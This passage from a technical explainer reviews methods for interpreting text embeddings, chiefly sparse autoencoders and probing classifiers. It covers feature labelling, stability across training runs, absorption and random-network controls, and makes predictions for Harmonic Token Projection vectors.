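The second part is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Training could reduce the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the directions very long, so it normally fixes each direction at length 1. The penalty also causes shrinkage. If x is (4, 0) and λ is 1, the loss for the contracts feature is (4 − h)² + h, which is lowest at h = 3.5 instead of 4.

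Top-k SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. With k = 1, the lease agreement would keep its 4 for contracts and lose its 3 for housing, and the squared error would be 9. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of texts, so a complicated text can use more features than a simple one. Some features may stop activating during training. To revive them, O'Neill and colleagues add a loss term that trains these dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

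### Naming the features

Training produces thousands of numbered but unnamed features. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated a feature most, along with some that didn't activate it, and had it write a label for what set the first group apart. They then gave a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, only the label and six other abstracts, one at a time, three that activated the feature and three that did not. GPT-4o-mini rated each abstract from −1 (feature certainly off) to +1 (feature certainly on), and the label's score was the correlation between these ratings and whether the feature was actually active.

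This tests a label on new texts, and the made-up "water column" in the table of random numbers would fail it. But the test is fairly easy when the inactive texts are a random sample. A feature that responds only to neutron stars could be labelled "compact stars" and still score well, because few random astronomy abstracts are about white dwarfs or black holes. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately included texts from neighbouring clusters in their question-based method.

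A label can also be right about whether a feature is active but wrong about how strongly. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) also test this. They sort documents into bands by how strongly they activate a feature, ask a language model to guess each document's band from the label, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the guessed and true bands. They use 10 documents to write a label and 50 to test it.

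### SAEs on text embeddings

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate SAEs on OpenAI text-embedding-3-small embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Their three main SAEs had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, with 16, 32 and 64 active per abstract, respectively. Median label scores were 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, and they tended to be higher for smaller SAEs with fewer active features. Some features represented narrow scientific topics, while others represented things like humorous writing or criticism of a theory.

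They also grouped features that activate together into families. A broad parent feature is active in many abstracts, and each narrower child is active in some of the same ones. In astronomy, a parent was active with its children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children were with each other. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy was much less clear. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that passed the labelling tests.

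O'Neill and colleagues also used features to steer a search. Since the decoder only adds up directions, changing an activation from 2 to 0 subtracts twice that feature's direction from the query's embedding. For 50 queries in each field, they switched off one active feature and raised an unrelated one, then retrieved ten papers before and after the change. A language model compared the two lists and tried to pick the changed features from five options. When the changed query still had a cosine of 0.75 with the original, the model was right about 20% more often than when another language model had reworded the query to produce the same effect. Because the judge was a language model, the experiment doesn't show whether researchers would find the new results more useful.

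Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, used SimLM, a model built for search, to embed 8.8 million web passages and half a million search queries. On these embeddings they trained SAEs that had 32 times as many features as an embedding has coordinates. To measure how much the SAEs lose, they searched with the SAEs' copies instead of the original embeddings. The search score below is the average of 1/r over all queries, where r is the rank of the first relevant passage. A query with no relevant passage in the top ten scores zero. In the intruder test, which is word intrusion with passages instead of words, a language model had to spot the one passage that didn't activate a feature among nine that strongly did.

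| Active features | Search score | Intruder test |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.328 | 0.859 |
| 48 | 0.338 | 0.829 |
| 64 | 0.347 | 0.808 |
| 128 | 0.371 | 0.764 |
| Original embedding | 0.411 | not applicable |

Allowing more active features makes the reconstructed embeddings more accurate but the features harder to interpret. Even with 128 active features, the reconstructed embeddings score about 10% lower on search than the originals.

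Park and colleagues also tested the labels on people, which few studies of embeddings do. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the highest-ranked features had labels about financial benchmarks in 1960, income, and the decade's culture and fashion. Given only such labels and their activations, people picked the right passage out of ten 94% of the time. The other nine were random, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough. In a second test, people saw a query, two passages and their labels, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, against 50% by chance. This test measures simulatability with real people, but it doesn't show how much the labels contributed, because people could also have judged from the passages themselves and the reported results include no group that saw the passages without labels.

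### Explaining a similarity score with features

To see why two texts are similar, a person could list the features active in both. With 32 active features per text, the list has at most 32 entries, compared with an average of 449 shared answers for CQG-MBQA. Unlike word counts, features can connect different words for the same thing. The lawyer's search for "tenant" and a case about a "lessee" might both activate a feature labelled "rental disputes".

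However, the shared features don't add up to the whole score. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and we leave out the decoder's constant, the dot product of two copies is

x̂ · x̂′ = Σᵢ hᵢh′ᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢh′ⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

The first sum covers the shared features, and the second covers pairs of different features whose directions aren't exactly at right angles. If one text activates only "tenants" and the other only "lessees", and these two directions have a cosine of 0.8, the texts also have a cosine of 0.8 with no active feature in common. A reader who saw only the list of shared features might conclude that the score was a mistake. The original embeddings also contain whatever the SAE doesn't reconstruct, which has no label.

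Park and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the score. They rank passages with a version of BM25's formula that treats features as words and activations as word counts. Only features shared by the query and the passage contribute to the score, so the explanation is complete. On the same web passages, this method scored 0.368, compared with 0.183 for BM25 on ordinary words and 0.340 for SPLADE-max, a trained model that gives weights to words. SPLADE-max did better on a smaller set of queries from 2020. The new method scores lower than SimLM's own embeddings on the web passages, but a user can trace each result to a list of features.

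### One feature for Ajax

*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) applies the same approach to E5, a widely used open model whose embeddings have 1,024 coordinates. Shin and Kim trained an SAE with 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time, on about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The SAE's reconstructions explained 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings.

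GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature by looking for a common thread in the sentences that activated it most, and could answer that there was none. Many labels are very specific, such as references to the number 21, sentences with "there is", or descriptions of the places a storm hit hardest. Feature 1427 responds to "Ajax", whether the sentence is about the Dutch football club, a British warship or the hero of the Trojan War. Shin and Kim call it polysemantic, meaning that it mixes unrelated meanings. "The word Ajax" would be an accurate label, but the feature would then be no more informative than a word count. Another feature seems to respond partly to spelling, since its top sentences include one about software called Rosetta and one about a school called Rosemont.

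The median feature is active in only about one sentence in 100,000, or roughly 38 of the 3.8 million. Yet the average must be 32/12,288, or about one in 384, so a minority of common features accounts for most activations. Park and colleagues found that the common features in their SAEs tend to be abstract and hard to interpret, and they reduce the weight of these features when they show people an explanation. A list of well-labelled examples could therefore make the explanation of an ordinary sentence seem clearer than it would be.

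Shin and Kim demonstrate steering by setting feature 4940, labelled "Industrial Safety", to zero in the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." The sentence that had ranked first fell to ninth, and sentences about changes to rules moved up. This fits the label, but removing safety from the query did not make the rest of it more precise. One of the sentences that moved up is about permits for film and photography crews and has nothing to do with machinery.

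### Different training runs, different features

If an SAE found the real parts of an embedding, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. After nine runs of the smaller SAE, about 35% of features still appeared in only one run.

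At least some of the unshared features were meaningful. One run had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone using only the second SAE couldn't tell that the first feature could exist.

Some earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such findings to smaller SAEs and the L1 penalty, which they found more stable than top-k. Overlap between seeds fell as they added features or let more of them activate at once, and rose with longer training.

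In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The stable features mattered far more to the SAEs' reconstructions of the layer's activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable features did little damage to either, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

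Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from different runs lie in much the same region of the space. This is a local version of the rotation problem for word vectors. Suppose one run finds three directions at right angles, and another finds a direction midway between them. The new direction has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the three, so it fails the 0.7 test even though it lies in the space they span. A reader can trust that a label from such a region reflects something there, but the labelled feature may be only one of several ways to divide the region.

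It may be possible to identify the reliable features from a single training run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on a small Pythia model, using three seeds for each setting. With 64 active features, 64% of all features were stable across seeds. The figure was 56% with 128 active features and close to zero with 256, though 256 is hardly sparse for vectors with only 512 coordinates. Lim and colleagues then predicted stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

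These experiments used vectors from inside language models, so the percentages may not hold for E5 or text-embedding-3-small. Anyone who wants to rely on a feature of a text embedding can repeat the test by training a second SAE.

### Splitting and absorption

The list of features also depends on the size of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests whether SAEs find a complete list of basic features. Some features from a larger SAE improve a smaller SAE's reconstructions when inserted into it, so the smaller SAE's list was incomplete. Training another SAE on the directions of an existing one shows that many of these directions are combinations of others, so the larger list isn't made of basic units either. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that a feature in a small SAE trained on text embeddings often split into several narrower ones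 in a larger SAE.

Leask answers his own objection by suggesting that users choose the dictionary size that suits their task. This seems reasonable for a search tool, since a library can usefully have either 50 subject headings or 5,000. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to say which features an embedding really contains.

Absorption is a more misleading fault. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion", but the SAE can often lower its loss by adding the L direction to the "lion" feature and leaving the general feature off. If the two directions are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points along their sum needs an activation of only √2, which cuts the penalty to about 1.41λ with the same reconstruction accuracy. Under top-k, the change frees a place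 for another feature. The general feature then looks like "starts with L" in almost every test but is inactive for "lion".

An inactive feature therefore doesn't show that a text lacks the property. If a narrower feature for evictions had absorbed "rental disputes", a filter that kept only cases where "rental disputes" was active would drop the eviction cases. Random test texts would rarely include enough of these exceptions to lower the label's score. Absorption doesn't always happen, though. The feature families that O'Neill and colleagues describe depend on broad and narrow features being active together. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in the SAEs they checked, although they warn that the usual test may not suit the part of the network those SAEs were trained on.

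### Random networks and random directions

An accurate label for an SAE feature may not be evidence that the model has learned a concept. Thomas Heap and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that these SAEs could also produce features with plausible labels. A likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own starting vector, which leaves a recognizable trace in later vectors. A feature can therefore be accurately labelled "the word guitar" even if the network has learned nothing about guitars.

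*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values and the SAE learned only when to activate them. In a looser version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

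The looser version did almost as well as a normal SAE. Its labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.5 for guessing. It also matched or beat the normal SAE at editing one fact about a place without changing others. With fully random directions, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74. In one setting, these random directions still matched the normal SAE at identifying a text's topic or sentiment from a single feature. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit a given topic by chance.

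The looser version leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can be 0.8 parts the random start and 0.6 parts something learned. In a space of 2,304 coordinates, where unrelated directions typically have cosines of about 0.02, a learned part of 0.6 is substantial. The result therefore shows that a high label score is compatible with mostly random directions, but not that learned directions are unnecessary. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. Studies of text embeddings could include the same controls with little extra work.

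### Simpler methods and what SAEs add

SAEs don't always justify the effort. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that SAEs can do worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. Dugan and colleagues note that simple classifiers trained on SAE features perform about as well as those trained on the original vectors, but no better. Someone who already knows which property to look for can usually train a classifier for it without an SAE.

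Dugan and colleagues reply that the main benefit is being able to inspect the classifier, and they built a detector of AI-written text to show this. They fine-tuned existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, kept only features whose labels scored above 0.7, and trained a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these features. A user who disputes a decision can see the labels of the features that contributed most. On data like the training set, the classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 91.0, compared with 98.0 for an opaque fine-tuned model. On a test set with different kinds of text, it scored 92.2 and the opaque model scored 75.2. A classifier based on grammar and punctuation scored 72.0.

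Filtering features by their labels makes the explanation more trustworthy, because an unlabelled feature can no longer influence the decision. The same filtering could work for similarity scores. A search system could compare texts using only features that passed a strict labelling test and reappeared in a second training run, and its developers could then measure how much accuracy it loses.

### Exact arithmetic, uncertain labels

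A trained SAE is as explicit as Schmitz's formula. The SAE in the E5 study computes feature 4940 by multiplying the 1,024 coordinates of the embedding by fixed weights, adding a constant, and keeping the result if it is among the 32 largest. Anyone with the weights can check every step. But like "the sine of the remainder on division by 7", this exact definition does little to help a reader understand what the feature means.

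The label "Industrial Safety" is a useful hypothesis about what the weights respond to, but it could be too broad, too narrow, or accurate only for the strongest examples. Unlike in question-based embeddings, a language model writes the description after the feature has been learned, so some features may have no good description in ordinary language.

Even from a correct label, a reader can learn only that E5 placed a sentence in the direction of industrial safety, not which words led to that placement. Because labels are texts, people usually search for them by similarity, which introduces further errors. Yan and colleagues search for features by comparing a word with the labels in an embedding space, and their searches for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News.

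### Training an SAE on Harmonic Token Projection

Nobody appears to have trained an SAE on Schmitz's sentence vectors, but we can roughly infer from his formula what would happen. A sentence vector is a weighted sum of word vectors, and the vectors of different words are nearly at right angles. With 20,000 words in the vocabulary and only 512 coordinates, there are far more directions than coordinates, and each sentence uses only a few of those directions. The superposition hypothesis describes the same situation, except that here we know in advance what the directions stand for.

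When the embedding of a sentence with ten different, equally weighted words is scaled to length 1, each word contributes about 1/√10, or 0.32, along its own direction. If an SAE had one feature for each word, its encoder would output about 0.32 for each word in the sentence and about 0 for any other, with noise of about 0.04 in both cases. The highest output among 20,000 absent words should be about 0.18, so keeping the ten largest activations would nearly always pick out the right ten words.

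So an SAE that worked as a word list would reconstruct embeddings well with few active features, but it is less certain that training would find it. Korznikov and colleagues ran a comparable test on artificial vectors, each the sum of about 20 directions drawn from 3,200 random ones in 100 coordinates. When all the directions were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much rarer than others, top-k recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Ten-word sentences in 512 coordinates should be easier. But word frequencies are very uneven, so the SAE would probably find "guitar" and miss "theorbo" unless the training set was very large. It might also merge words that nearly always occur together, such as "Los" and "Angeles", for the same reason that "lion" can absorb "starts with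 L".

If the dictionary turned out to be a word list, its features would be much easier to read than Schmitz's coordinates. But their meaning would come from the words in the sentences, not from the remainders. An SAE trained on random word codes should find the same list, and a program that counts words would produce it without training.

The experiment could still be a useful test of automated labelling, because the correct labels can be found. A researcher could encode every word in a dictionary with Schmitz's formula and see which code lies closest to a feature's direction. A language model given five sentences about guitars might label the feature "music", and that label would probably score well against random sentences, even though the feature would not activate on a sentence about a violin. The share of labels that named only the right word would show how far to trust the same procedure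 on E5, where the correct labels are unknown.

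## Probing and whether meaning lies in the vector or in its reader

A sparse autoencoder finds its own features, and people then have to work out what those features mean. A probe is a small model that predicts a property chosen in advance, such as whether a word is a noun, from the word's embedding. To test for that property, a researcher computes the embeddings of words already labelled as nouns or not, trains the probe on some of them without changing the embeddings, and measures its accuracy on the rest.

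The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities:

p = softmax(Ax + b)

Here x is the vector, A has one row of weights per answer, and b has one constant per answer. Softmax makes the results positive and scales them to sum to 1. Larger probes add one or two hidden layers, so they can combine coordinates in more complicated ways.

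High accuracy shows that the vector and the probe together are enough to predict the property, but not how much each contributed. In the earlier example of a delivery company, codes A and B both identify its four messages exactly. A linear probe can classify all four messages correctly from code A, whose first digit marks complaints, but at most three from code B, in which a complaint has two equal digits. A probe that can also multiply the two digits gets all four right from either code. A researcher who saw only the lower score couldn't tell whether code B lacked the information or her probe was too simple to extract it.

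### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English news text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The word vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 network that computes a word's vector from its sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag for all its occurrences, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

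| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorize nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer barely reduced its accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, didn't reliably help.

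Selectivity can also change which vectors look better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because word identity is easier to read from it.

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to this one. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task just memorizes each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for new words, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a different problem. Its probe, which prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. Judged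 by that gap, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the same paper had ranked it the most selective. A vector that makes a word easy to recognize also makes any fixed label for that word easier to learn, so the control's assumption that vectors can't help with random labels is doubtful.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses this method, giving each word a random tag to check that a probe hasn't simply learned that "walk" is a verb. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That seems too strong, since the same ELMo vectors have a selectivity of 26.0 or 4.5 depending on the probe.

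A control works better when it targets a specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies patching, or copying an internal vector from one run of a language model into another. The vectors come from a model's step-by-step reasoning, and probes predict which patches will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a vector's position alone. One control therefore gives all vectors at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps the effect of position but removes any other link between vectors and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect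 ranking scores 1.

### Counting the effort as well as the errors

A probe that finds a simple rule and a probe that memorizes a long list can end up equally accurate. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, separate them by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who already has the vectors. In their online code, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any help. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

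length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where each probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Suppose there are 100 words with yes-or-no labels. If a probe trained on the first 10 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for each remaining word, the total code length is 10 + 90 × 0.152, or about 24 bits. If a probe on a second set of vectors needs 80 words to become that good, the total is 80 + 20 × 0.152, or about 83 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the property was much harder to learn from the second set.

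Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. The lengths below, in thousands of bits, come from a second kind of code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself. The online code gave similar results.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
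| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

In the context-free layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. Each word has one vector there and one random tag, but its real tag can change with the sentence. Describing the real tags still takes about 40% fewer bits, which shows that they have more structure. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten.

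### What a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader part of the definition of information. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. If a rule f gives the correct answer y the probability f[x](y) when it sees the vector x, the reader's remaining uncertainty is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule f in V can reach

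and the usable information is how much the vector lowers it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means that the reader receives no vector. Xu and colleagues also require that a reader can always ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative.

For the delivery company's messages, a linear probe can use 1 bit from code A and 0 bits from code B. With code B, it does best by giving complaint and praise a 50% probability each for every message, because any weight that helps with some messages hurts as much with others. It could still classify three of the four messages correctly by favoring one label for some of them, but the penalty for a confident error on the fourth would cancel the gain. A reader that can check whether the two digits are equal gets 1 bit from either code. If V contains every possible rule, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information,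 which is equal for all reversible codes, as Pimentel and colleagues showed.

Processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does in Xu and colleagues' example, but it can't increase mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this idea to learned representations, where a vector that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of information about it but little that a given predictor can use.

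*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative" and gives a version for single examples, which can be negative when the reader would have done better without the input. The measure still has a definite value once V is specified, and Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate of it if V isn't too complex.

### Random encoders as a baseline

Even a simple reader can do well with vectors from an untrained encoder. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used random networks to combine pretrained word vectors into sentence vectors. Their simplest encoder multiplies each word vector by a fixed random matrix and pools the results. Another, an echo state network, processes the sentence word by word through random connections. They trained only a linear classifier on the sentence vectors.

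On ten standard tasks, the best random encoder for each task came within 1.7 points on average of InferSent, an encoder trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs. It beat SkipThought, which took about a month to train, by 0.4 points, though SkipThought used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela also ran probing tests, and some of the accuracies are below.

| Property | Random table | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
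|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Subject singular or plural | 81.5 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses swapped | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

InferSent scores 86.8% on tense, but an untrained network does almost as well, so the score alone doesn't show that training taught InferSent about tense. The word vectors already carry most of that information, and a random combination of them preserves it. The trained encoders have a clearer advantage when the property depends on word order, but even there the echo state network beats InferSent at detecting swapped neighbouring words. Vector length matters too. A plain average of the 300-number word vectors scored 87.5% on the word-content test, while the random table,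 which made vectors of 4,096 numbers, scored 97.1%.

Only the way these encoders combine words is random. Their word vectors were learned from large amounts of text, so results with these encoders don't show that a sentence vector can work without learned word meanings.

### Whether anything uses what the probe finds

A probe can find a property that doesn't affect what the embedding does. Suppose a recruitment tool represents every man's CV as (4, 3) and every woman's as (4, −3). A probe can predict sex perfectly from the second coordinate. If the job description's vector is (2, 0), all applicants have a cosine of 0.8 with it, so sex doesn't affect the ranking. If the job description's vector is (4, 3) instead, men score 1 and women score 0.28.

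An auditor can test this by intervening on the vectors. If w is the direction that the probe uses, scaled to length 1, she can remove it from every vector v:

v′ = v − (v · w)w

With the job description (4, 3), removing the second coordinate makes all the applicants' scores equal, so the difference came from that coordinate. Real embeddings often spread a property over several directions, so she would have to train a new probe after each removal until none succeeded. As a control, she should also test removing the same number of random directions, since any damage to a vector may change some rankings.

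In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this idea to BERT and called it amnesic probing. They removed the linearly readable information about a property, such as part of speech, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on that property. Probe accuracy is therefore not enough to establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The patching study avoids part of this problem by intervening first, so its labels describe how a vector changed the model's output.

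### Predictions for Harmonic Token Projection

Nobody appears to have published a probe of Schmitz's vectors, but his formula is explicit enough to predict some results. All the accuracies below are predictions that assume 512 coordinates, lowercase words and the Python package's default moduli.

A linear probe should score well on words from its training set. For a yes-or-no question such as "is it a noun?", it has 513 adjustable numbers, and the vectors of different words point in nearly unrelated directions. It should therefore be able to fit 500 training words perfectly, even if their answers are shuffled. The Penn Treebank has tens of thousands of different words, too many for a linear probe to memorize. It would probably learn the frequent ones and confuse many of the rare ones, reaching perhaps 75–90% accuracy on running text made up of words it has seen. A probe with a large hidden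 layer should do better, but no probe could fully distinguish the noun "love" from the verb, because the word has the same vector in both uses.

The probe should do little better on unseen words than always guessing the most common tag. Learning that "doctor" is a noun doesn't help with "physician" or even "doctors", since their vectors are about as far from "doctor" as any others. A probe on GloVe vectors should do much better on new words, because words with similar uses are close together. Selectivity for Schmitz's vectors should be near zero, except that rare words are mostly nouns and names, so a probe that guesses "noun" for unfamiliar words does better on real tags than on random ones. Shuffling the real tags among words of similar frequency would remove this advantage, much as the patching study shuffled labels within a position.

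For "ends in s", the vector determines the answer, and a program that decodes the word with the Chinese Remainder Theorem would always be right. A linear probe can't do that arithmetic. On the seven-hour clock from the earlier example, with L_max = 3, "gas", "was", "yes", "its" and "bus" are at hours 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6. "Cat" shares hour 6 with "bus", and "car" shares hour 4 with "its". The earlier letters scatter the words ending in "s" around the clock, and the same should happen on nearly all the other clocks. If a linear probe were tested on new words, half of them ending in "s", its accuracy should be close to 50%. The usable information would be close to 0 bits per word for a linear reader, compared with 1 bit for a reader that decodes the word first.

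The clock with modulus 257 is an exception, and it makes a different property, word length, readable. Its remainder depends only on the sum of the letter codes. Lowercase letter codes average about 108, so a five-letter word usually adds up to around 540, which leaves a remainder near 25. A six-letter word usually leaves a remainder near 130, which is nearly on the opposite side of the clock.

| Word | Letters | Remainder on division by 257 | Cosine coordinate |
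|---|---|---|---|
| table | 5 | 6 | 0.99 |
| house | 5 | 34 | 0.67 |
| garden | 6 | 111 | −0.91 |
| doctor | 6 | 137 | −0.98 |

A probe should therefore be able to tell new five-letter words from new six-letter ones almost perfectly, using a single coordinate. The pattern doesn't extend to all other lengths, because seven-letter words fall on the same side as five-letter ones. Word length could also affect the results of other tests, since it is related to part of speech and plurals are longer than singulars. A fair test of "ends in s" has to match the two groups for length.

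Sentence vectors should also do well when the question is whether a sentence contains a given word. As in the sparse autoencoder example, a word's code stands out clearly in the vector of a short sentence that contains it. A linear probe could easily detect "guitar" without training, because the code for "guitar" can serve as its weights. A probe for swapped neighbouring words should perform exactly at chance, because averaging discards word order.

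An experiment could test these predictions by training the same linear probe on Schmitz's codes, seeded random codes and GloVe vectors, using a few thousand words for training and 4,000 others for testing. It would include shuffled labels as a control and also measure online description length. It could add a vector that marks only each word's last letter, from which a linear probe should learn "ends in s" after a handful of examples. With 4,000 balanced test words, accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. If Schmitz's codes reached 60% on "ends in s" after matching for length while random codes stayed at 50%, the codes would make more of a word's spelling accessible than this derivation implies.

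### A whole network as the reader

A linear probe is a weak reader, and a far more powerful one might be able to use a code that the probe can't read. Schmitz suggests this when he proposes his encoding as a first layer for neural networks, to provide "a stable and interpretable initialization". Language models normally begin with a table of learned vectors, one per token. Andrey Bochkov has trained models that replace this table with fixed codes.

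Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, drew each token as an image in a standard Unicode font, resized it to 32 × 32 pixels, and compressed the 1,024 pixels with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. This step is fitted to the images, so the vectors aren't purely analytic, but they are built without information about how people use the words. The vectors cluster by token length instead of meaning. Bochkov froze them and trained transformers of up to 0.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion tokens, alongside models of the same design with learned input vectors.

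The training curves of the frozen and learned versions were nearly identical. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, one frozen model scored 22.29% and its learned counterpart 11.37%. Random guessing would get 25%, so neither model demonstrated any knowledge, and a score as low as 11% probably reflects a problem with the answer format or the scoring. The scores therefore don't support Bochkov's conclusion that learned input vectors interfere with reasoning because they have to represent both a token's form and its meaning. The training curves are better evidence of how the two versions compare. In another run, Bochkov replaced the glyphs with random black-and-white noise, and the model still learned, though 5 to 10 times more slowly.

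His later work uses an even simpler code. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026), each of 65,536 tokens has a number, and the input is that number written in binary as 16 zeros and ones, repeated 64 times to fill 1,024 coordinates. The meaning of each coordinate is easy to state. The first, for example, records whether the token's number is odd. A second version scrambles the bits with a fixed reversible rule. A follow-up, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026), trains five larger models on 100 billion tokens each, one with a learned table and four with variants of the fixed code.

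| Model size and test | Learned table | Fixed codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, perplexity on held-out text | 2.44 | 2.36 and 2.39 |
| 0.5 billion, HellaSwag | 31.3 | 32.3 and 31.8 |
| 0.5 billion, LAMBADA | 22.4 | 21.2 and 22.0 |
| 1.7–1.8 billion, PIQA | 72.7 | 70.5 to 71.5 |
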